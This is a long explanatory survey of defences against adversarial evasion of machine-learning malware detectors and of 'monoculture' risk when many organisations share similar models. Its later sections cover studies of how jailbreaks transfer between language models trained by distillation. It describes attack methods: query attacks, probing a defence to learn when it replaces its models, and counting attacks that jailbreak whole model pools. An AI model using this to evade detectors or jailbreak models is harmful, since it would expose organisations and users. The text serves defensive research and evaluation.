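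StratDef was tested on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. The attackers had the training data but didn't know which models StratDef used. At the highest threat level, StratDef's accuracy reached 52.6% on DREBIN and 100% on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, an undefended neural network was 7% accurate, and a majority vote among the same models was at most 30% accurate. The Variety versions of StratDef did slightly better than those that used the highest-scoring models. Choosing among models with equal odds did worse than either method of setting the odds, as expected when some models are much easier to beat than others.

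However, much of the protection seems to have come from adversarial training. Single models with high levels of it exceeded 50% on DREBIN and 90% on SLEIPNIR, close to StratDef's best results. The game-theoretic version used at most 30% of its selected models against the strong attacker, and sometimes only one. Windows programs were easier to defend because the attacker could add features but not remove them.

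When no attacks are expected, StratDef uses its most accurate model and so loses no accuracy. Without information about the threat, it defaults to its defense against the strongest attacker. The any-flag rule had a false positive rate as high as 25% on DREBIN in these tests. At that rate, 10 million benign files would produce 2.5 million false alarms. Five detectors with false positive rates of only 5.6% each would together reach 25% if their errors were independent.

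In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) then tested StratDef and three other switching defences on the same two collections and a newer set of Android apps, AndroZoo. All four were more than 90% accurate on unaltered test sets that were half malware. One kind of attack built files to fool surrogate models and relied on the same files fooling the defence. The other saw only the defence's answers and altered a file repeatedly until the defence classified it as benign. Neither attacker knew that the target switched between models.

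| Collection | Transfer attacks, average success | Transfer attacks, highest | Query attacks, average success | Query attacks, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| SLEIPNIR | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |
| AndroZoo | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |

The transfer figures count only files that had already evaded the surrogates, and the query averages include some defences that don't switch. Query attacks beat most of the defences in fewer than 100 to 150 attempts.

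Two of the four defences failed largely because they hardly switched models. MTDeep, which Sengupta and colleagues had developed for images, calculated that its best policy was to always use one model. DeepMTD creates new models only when the system is idle, and in practice its answers hardly changed. A third defence, Morphence, replaces its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such submitted one file thousands of times and worked out that this number was about 1,000. An attacker who knew this could finish the attack before the models were replaced.

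StratDef did switch, and it held up best against transfer attacks. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1% of the files built by the attacker without training data got past it. The query attack was much more successful there. Because StratDef can give different answers for the same file, Rashid and Such submitted each successful file 100 times. In the transfer tests, these files got past StratDef again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. They got past the other defences every time.

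A file that beats only one of two equally used models evades detection half the time. The figures therefore suggest that StratDef's models shared few weaknesses on SLEIPNIR and many on DREBIN. This reading is rough because StratDef can use more than two models and choose among them with uneven odds. Even a low figure means limited protection if the attacker can keep resubmitting the file, because five attempts at even odds succeed at least once 97% of the time. The company could prevent this by always sending identical files to the same model.

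The any-flag rule was among the hardest defences to beat in the 2023 tests. The attacker without training data never got past it with transfer attacks on SLEIPNIR, and succeeded with query attacks only about 20% of the time on DREBIN. The rule again produced many more false alarms than most of the alternatives.

An attacker who knew how these defences worked would probably have done better. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests on Gmail's file-type classifier, an attacker who knew the training method regained much of their success against altered models by training more surrogates.

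### Training several models together

An ensemble can also merge its members' scores, and the developer can train the members together to resist attack. Li and Li (2020) tried this on Android malware in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*. They compared six detectors: an ordinary neural network, three adversarially trained networks, and two adversarially trained ensembles. To make the members of one ensemble less alike, they trained most of them against different attacks and one on unaltered files.

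They ran 26 attacks, including mixed attacks that try several methods on each file and keep the most damaging result. The networks trained against a mixed attack caught more malware, both altered and unaltered, than the ordinary network. But they also wrongly flagged more benign apps, and their F1 scores on unaltered files fell. Combining networks into an ensemble lowered accuracy further on both benign and malicious files.

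None of the six detectors withstood either the strongest mixed attacks or attacks that made malware resemble benign apps. A mixed attack also markedly reduced detection by the products on VirusTotal. Ensembles helped when their members were already robust, but had unpredictable effects when the members were easy to beat.

Li and Li's mathematical analysis helps explain this. They measure each network's error as the average squared difference between its scores on attacked files and those of an ideal network. If the members' errors don't tend to cancel out, the error of an ensemble of l members is at least the best member's error divided by l. So five members can at best cut the error to a fifth of the best member's, and only if their errors are uncorrelated. If all five have the same error and every pair's errors correlate at 0.8, averaging their scores leaves 84% of that error (0.2 + 0.8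 × 0.8). The ensemble's error has no upper limit if the members are bad enough.

Li and Li found that the robust ensemble relied on less informative features, such as whether an app contained a particular component for showing Google ads. This could explain both its robustness and its lower accuracy on ordinary apps.

*TRS*, which also contains the bounds on transfer discussed earlier, tested whether a developer can directly train image networks to have dissimilar gradients. Its training method penalises each pair of networks for the absolute cosine of the angle between their gradients. Without the absolute value, the penalty would favour exactly opposite gradients, and the networks would tend to contradict each other, which is no more useful than pairing a detector with its opposite. A second penalty makes the networks smoother by limiting the steepest gradient near each training image.

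The table shows the share of images that each ensemble still classified correctly when the attacker had full access to the ensemble. FGSM is a one-step attack, and PGD here takes 50 steps. The number beside each attack is the largest change allowed to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. DVERGE is an earlier method that trains networks to rely on different fragile features.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.02 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.01 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.02 | MNIST digits, PGD 0.15 |
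|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% | 28.8% |
| Dissimilar gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissimilar gradients, smooth only at each image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 30.2% |
| Full TRS method | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 85.1% |

An ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients drops to zero accuracy under a 50-step attack, even when the attacker can change each pixel only half as much as in the one-step attack. Under the one-step attack, this ensemble looks better than one trained with the full method, so a developer who tested only that attack would choose the wrong defence.

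The full method did much better, and the paper describes its loss of accuracy on unaltered images as negligible. But when an attack changed pixels by 0.02, only about 5 steps out of 255, the ensemble classified about 15% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the digits, a different attack called EAD reduced its accuracy to 1.4%. Much of the improvement may come from the smoothness penalty making each network harder to fool on its own, rather than from dissimilarity between the networks.

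### Randomising one detector's threshold

A company can introduce some uncertainty without a second model by varying the threshold of its best detector. Suppose that for each file it picks a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 at random, with equal odds, and flags the file if its score reaches that threshold. If 0.15% of benign files score at least 0.3 and 0.05% score at least 0.5, the average false positive rate is 0.1%. That gives 10,000 false alarms on 10 million benign files, the same as for the single detector above.

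Suppose that a fixed threshold of 0.4 would also give 0.1%. The two policies treat altered malware differently.

| Score of the altered file | Gets past fixed threshold of 0.4 | Gets past random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Never | Never |
| 0.45 | Never | Half the time |
| 0.35 | Always | Half the time |
| 0.25 | Always | Always |

Randomising the threshold helps against an attacker who can lower a file's score to 0.35 but no further, and hurts against one who can only lower it to 0.45. It makes no difference against an attacker who can reach 0.25, because every file that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. For the same reason, an attacker facing two thresholds on one detector can aim at the stricter one, whereas two different detectors can force the attacker to choose which to target.

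The method is therefore most useful when further changes are hard for the attacker to make, or when the attacker stops as soon as a file passes. For instance, the pared-down files that Song and colleagues built to evade antivirus products would often end up just below the threshold. As with switching between models, the company should reuse the same random draw whenever it sees a file again.

On ordinary files, the best detector still makes every decision. Even so, detection may be slightly worse than with a fixed threshold in between, which usually catches at least as much ordinary malware for the same number of false alarms.

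### What to measure before adding a weaker model

Suppose a company has a good detector, A, and is considering adding a less accurate one, B, because it makes different mistakes. Under the any-flag rule, A still checks every file, so malware that B misses does no extra harm, and only B's false alarms reduce accuracy. If the company instead picks A or B at random for each file, with equal odds, A no longer checks about half of the files, and the malware B misses among them also reduces accuracy. The company therefore needs to know the detectors' false-alarm and miss rates separately, not just their overall error rates.

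The company should count the benign files that A flags, that B flags and that both flag, at the thresholds it would use in practice. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 benign files would produce about 10 false alarms, too few for a good estimate. With about 100,000 files, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 20%.

For the attack tests, the company should start with unaltered malware that both detectors catch, and check that the files still work after they are altered. It can then measure how often an attack on each detector succeeds and how often that attack also evades the other. It also needs c, the success rate of an attacker who targets both detectors at once. Testers should know how the detectors were trained and which rule combines them, and be free to change their methods in response. The company should repeat the test with more surrogates and queries until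 further effort stops raising the success rate or exceeds anything it expects from a real attacker.

If the company measures transfer but not c, it can badly overestimate what B is worth. Suppose it receives 10 million benign files and one targeted attack a year. Under the any-flag rule, B would add 10,000 false alarms a year at $10 each, or $100,000. A alone would let the attack in 90% of the time. With a transfer rate of 40%, the company would expect B to reduce that to 36%. B would then pay for itself if a successful attack cost more than about $185,000. But if an attacker who works on both detectors gets in 85% of the time, B prevents only one attack in 20, and a successful attack would have to cost more than $2 million for B to pay for itself.

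## What changes when many organisations use similar models?

Suppose that 20 companies each run one malware detector, and that an attacker builds a file that is sure to get past the detector at one of them. If the file gets past each of the other 19 with probability t, the expected number of breaches is

1 + 19t.

If the file costs 10 units to build and each breach brings in 1 unit, an attacker facing a transfer rate of t = 0.05 expects 1.95 breaches and a loss of about 8 units. At t = 0.9, the attacker expects 18.1 breaches and a profit of about 8 units. The attacker breaks even at about t = 0.47.

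When one company switches between two detectors, their similarity can at most double the attacker's success. Across 20 companies, similarity can raise the number of breaches from 1 to 20, and it can determine whether anyone builds the file at all.

Dissimilar detectors protect less as the number of companies grows. When t is 0.05, the attack is profitable if there are more than 181 companies. If t were 16.55%, the highest transfer rate that Song and colleagues measured between commercial antivirus products, the attack would cause about 4 breaches among 20 companies and would be profitable with 56 companies.

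Very different outcomes can also have the same expected number of breaches. At t = 0.5 the attacker expects 10.5 breaches. If the transfers are independent, nearly every attack breaches between 6 and 15 companies. If the other 19 detectors either all fail or all hold, half of the attacks breach one company and the other half breach all 20. The difference would matter to an insurer that covers all 20 companies, though it may not matter to the attacker.

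The formula assumes that the file reaches every company before any of them reacts. A company that notices the file can warn the others, and if they all run the same model, one update protects them all. Some of the harm from a monoculture therefore depends on how fast the attacker can get the file to every company.

The same concern applies to general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. It adds that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

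### Why companies may still choose the common model

A company that adopts a popular detector gets the full benefit of its accuracy but bears only part of the added risk. Suppose each of the 20 companies starts with its own detector and can switch to a more accurate common one. Switching reduces a company's losses from ordinary mistakes by 5 units a year, and a breach costs it 5 units. A file built against the common detector has a 90% chance of working at each other company that uses it and a 5% chance at each company that doesn't. The attacker builds at most one file a year, and only if doing so is profitable.

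If m companies use the common detector, a file built against it causes 1 + 0.9(m − 1) + 0.05(20 − m) expected breaches.

| Companies using the common detector | Expected breaches from one file | Does the attack pay? | Combined yearly gain of all 20 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 (file built for one private detector) | No | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | No | 50 |
| 11 | 10.45 | Yes | 2.75 |
| 20 | 18.1 | Yes | 9.5 |

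The first ten companies to adopt the common detector gain accuracy without losing security, because nobody attacks them. The eleventh makes the attack profitable. It still gains about 0.45 units on average, since it saves 5 units and has a 91% chance of losing 5, but its adoption costs the other companies about 48 units in total. In this example, every company does better by adopting the detector, whatever the others do, so all 20 adopt it. Their combined gain is then 9.5 units, compared with 50 if only ten had adopted it.

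Companies converge on the common model when each gains more from the model's accuracy than it expects to lose from breaches. But if a breach caused a loss of 50 units, the eleventh company would keep its own detector.

### Worse decisions without an attacker

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nobody attacks it. They model two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

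An invented example shows the mechanism. There are at least three candidates, one star and the rest equally ordinary. A human evaluator overlooks the star 40% of the time, and the algorithm does so 20% of the time. An evaluator that overlooks the star, whether human or algorithm, ranks that candidate last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the star.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
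|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method its rival uses, so both adopt it. One of them then hires the star 80% of the time, compared with 84% if both had kept their evaluators. The rate falls because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake when they share a ranking, whereas a separate evaluator might pick a star whom the first firm overlooked. The best arrangement would be for only one firm to use the algorithm, which would raise the rate to 92%.

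Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem considers two firms that hire in turn, and it covers a broad class of ranking methods that meet two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either must on average be better than its second choice. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to want its own ranking. Second, that firm must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, and so left better candidates behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better people if neither did.

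The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If one firm uses the algorithm, the other prefers its own evaluator because it values independence. As the algorithm improves, the second firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. But its evaluator would do better against a rival with a less accurate method, so both firms would gain if they both went back to their evaluators. A very slightly better algorithm makes adoption strictly profitable for each firm, but both are still worse off than if they had both kept their evaluators.

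The loss can be small. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect also depends on how rankings go wrong. Under the standard Plackett–Luce model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another model, with 15 candidates, it can help. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from it.

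Unlike shared vulnerability, this mechanism depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Companies don't compete for files. If 20 companies replace detectors that err on 5% of ordinary files with a shared one that errs on 2%, each company's error rate on those files falls to 2%, however many others use the same detector. Sharing the detector becomes a problem for them only when an attacker can reuse a file that evades it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is therefore not evidence that similar malware detectors are dangerous, although in both cases organisations make choices that are sensible individually and harmful together.

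Raghavan has since argued that the danger is limited. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that varied algorithms together contain more information than one of them alone, but argue that every firm could use a single algorithm that combines them all. If it were practical to build, this algorithm would do at least as well and often better.

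In the hiring example, a combined ranking that puts the star first whenever either human evaluator spots them would hire the star 84% of the time, the same rate as two separate evaluators. Combining detectors in this way would not remove the security problem. If all 20 companies ran the same combined detector, it might be much harder to beat, but the reward for beating it would be as large as possible.

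### How many attacks does it take to beat a whole pool?

The transfer rate describes one file and a pair of models. An attacker facing a large pool of models might instead build several files that each beat some of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this case in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. For a given original input, systemic adversarial robustness is the fewest distinct attacks that together beat a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means a few attacks are enough.

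Take five models, A to E, and suppose that an attacker can build only three altered versions of a file.

| Altered file | Models it beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C |
| 2 | D and E |
| 3 | B, C and D |

The attacker needs files 1 and 2 to beat all five models, so the measure is 2/5, or 0.4. One file is enough to beat three of the five, which gives a measure of 1/5, or 0.2. If each file beat only one model, the attacker would need five files to beat them all, and the measure would be 1.

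Nobody can list every possible attack on real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the measure with a greedy method. It searches for one attack that beats as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until its attacks have beaten enough models. If a joint attack beats none of the remaining models, the method attacks one model on its own, and drops that model if this fails too.

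The estimate can be too high for two reasons. One is that the best first step may be a poor start. In the example, files 1 and 3 both beat three models. If the method picks file 3, it still needs file 1 for A and file 2 for E, and gives 0.6 instead of 0.4. The other is that the search may miss attacks that exist. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that the number of attacks found is at most

1 + ln(τ)/α

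times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to beat and α is the smallest share of the best possible result that the search achieves at any step. Even with a perfect search (α = 1), five models give a factor of 2.6. The true minimum of two attacks would then allow an estimate of up to 5.2, which rules out nothing in a pool of five. For real models α is also unknown, and the authors present the theorem as a guide and not a guarantee.

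A high value of the measure may mean that the models have different weaknesses, but it may also mean that some of them have hardly any. The value is 1 by definition if no set of attacks beats enough models. So if model E could withstand every attack, the measure for all five models would rise from 0.4 to 1, even though A to D would be as alike as before.

### Varied pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 networks that read handwritten digits.

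| Pool | What differs between its networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Least varied | Random starting values | 98.0% |
| Middle | Also the training data and methods | 98.3% |
| Most varied | Also the network design | 99.2% |

The most varied pool was both the most accurate and the hardest to fool collectively. The difference was clear for small changes to the images and persisted as the permitted changes grew. Vorobeychik and Li's reasoning would suggest the opposite, because more accurate networks can disagree less on ordinary images.

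The comparison shows that a pool can be both accurate and hard to beat, but it can't isolate the effect of accuracy because the network designs also differed. Most networks in the third pool were convolutional, while all those in the other two were of a simpler type. If convolutional networks are individually harder to fool with small changes to the input, that alone would raise the measure.

A second experiment kept the designs fixed. The researchers trained a teacher network to 99.5% accuracy, had it label 240,000 more digit images, and trained the 20 varied networks on those labels. The number of attacks needed to beat 85% of the pool fell substantially. The success of attacks on individual networks hardly changed, so this drop is better evidence of a shared weakness. But the teacher's labels were probably almost all correct, so the shared images may have made the networks alike as much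 as the shared teacher did. Training the same networks on the same images with human labels would separate the two effects.

### Does a common teacher spread weaknesses?

Developers often improve a language model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a stronger one. If different companies distill from the same model, their models might also share its vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

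Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested one pool of eight language models from five developers and another of six models, including five versions of Qwen. They trained each pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus. At each stage they used 100 harmful requests and counted the attacks needed. The figures below for half of the pool are the reported measure multiplied by the pool's size.

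| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, beat all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, beat half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, beat all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, beat half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number of attacks needed to beat every model in a pool fell at each stage, but by very different amounts. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced it by about 25% for the eight-model pool but only 6% for the six-model pool. Training on the second teacher's outputs then reduced it by a further 6% for the eight models and 44% for the six.

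Part of the fall may come from models that became easier to jailbreak. A request counts as needing eight attacks if the search can't jailbreak all eight models, and a model that complies with the unaltered request counts as jailbroken without any attack. Suppose the search fails on half of the requests and needs three attacks for each of the others. The average is then 5.5. If extra training weakens the most resistant model, so that the search fails on only a quarter of the requests, the average drops to 4.25, even though the requests on which it succeeds still need three attacks each. That drop is close to the fall seen in the eight-model pool.

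A test on ten small models gives some idea of the size of this effect. As the models learned from DeepSeek-R1, their average individual robustness fell by 5.3%, and the measure of how hard it is to beat 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%. The drop for the pool was larger, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because one model that is hard to beat can have a large effect on the pool's measure.

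The study also lacks a comparison in which each model learns from a different teacher. Without it, the results can't separate the effect of a common teacher from that of further training in general, which can weaken a model's refusals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't report the language models' accuracy before or after training, so these results can't show whether better models share more weaknesses. The paper is also inconsistent about the second teacher, which is Claude Opus 4.6 in the abstract and main results but Opus 4.5 in the introduction and appendix. The appendix describes the eight-model pool as trained on Opus outputs and the six-model pool as trained on DeepSeek-R1's, but in the results both pools learn from both teachers.

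*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides stronger evidence that distillation passes weaknesses from one model to another. The researchers first compared 20 models from three families, using 10,329 attempted jailbreaks. They measured how similar two models were by checking which harmless requests each model represented internally as close to one another. Among pairs with very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength against one model was always a good predictor of its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so low similarity did not guarantee safety.

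The researchers then trained three student models on the answers that a teacher model from another family gave to 52,000 harmless requests. They used none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, and mixed in each student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. The similarity between student and teacher rose in all three cases, in one from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked well on the student also became more successful against the teacher.

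The teacher did not change during this experiment, so weaker safeguards in the target can't explain the result. That makes the result more convincing than the fall in the number of attacks on a pool, although it measures transfer from student to teacher, not between two students. Angell and colleagues also found that distillation had almost no effect on similarity within a family, where the models were already alike. A common teacher may therefore matter most for companies that chose models from different developers, hoping the models would fail in different ways.

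### Can training prevent models from failing together?

Organisations that must learn from the same data might still train models that rarely all fail on the same input. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when this is possible in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They consider ordinary mistakes with two labels and no attacker. A learner receives one dataset and must produce k models, each accurate on its own. They ask how likely all k models are to get a fixed input x wrong.

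Suppose each of k models has probability q of erring on an input x. If each model is trained on its own independent dataset, all k err with probability qᵏ. For three models with q at 10%, that is one in a thousand. If the models share one dataset, the probability may be far higher, because a gap in the data affects every model.

The paper proves that some gaps in detection can only be closed with more data. Suppose one kind of malware makes up one file in 1,000, and a detector can't recognise it without having seen an example. A shared training set of 1,000 files has about a 37% chance of containing no example, in which case all the detectors miss that malware, however many detectors there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 files, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. In general, for the hardest cases, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires the dataset to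 grow in proportion to log(1/γ).

Other mistakes come from chance events in training, such as the random starting values, and these are easier to avoid. Cohen and colleagues consider learning methods for which the random choices largely settle the answer. If such a method runs twice with the same random choices on two different datasets, the two models give x the same label with probability at least 1 − ρ. For inputs with q below one half, running the method k times on one dataset with fresh random choices then makes the probability of joint failure at most

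(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the learner might draw. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the limit for three models is 0.8%, and it applies to at least 90% of datasets. The remaining datasets may have gaps like those described above, which new random choices can't fix.

Methods with this property need a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Unless the property is useful for other reasons, Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler approach of splitting the data into k parts and training one model on each. Each model may be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the models' mistakes on a given input are independent. When some available model can classify every input correctly, two models trained on separate halves of the data can have a lower guaranteed rate of joint error than the standard worst-case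 rate for one model trained on all of it. So organisations that pool their data to improve accuracy could lose some protection against failing together.

These guarantees don't extend to targeted attacks. They cover an input fixed in advance, whereas an attacker looks for one on which the models fail. They also require q to be below one half, which excludes the inputs an attacker would want. If the learning method has a 99% chance of producing a model with at most 1% error, this condition holds for at least 96% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose from the rest or build a new one. For a file that most models trained in this way would misclassify, 2q is above 1, so the bound gives no protection.
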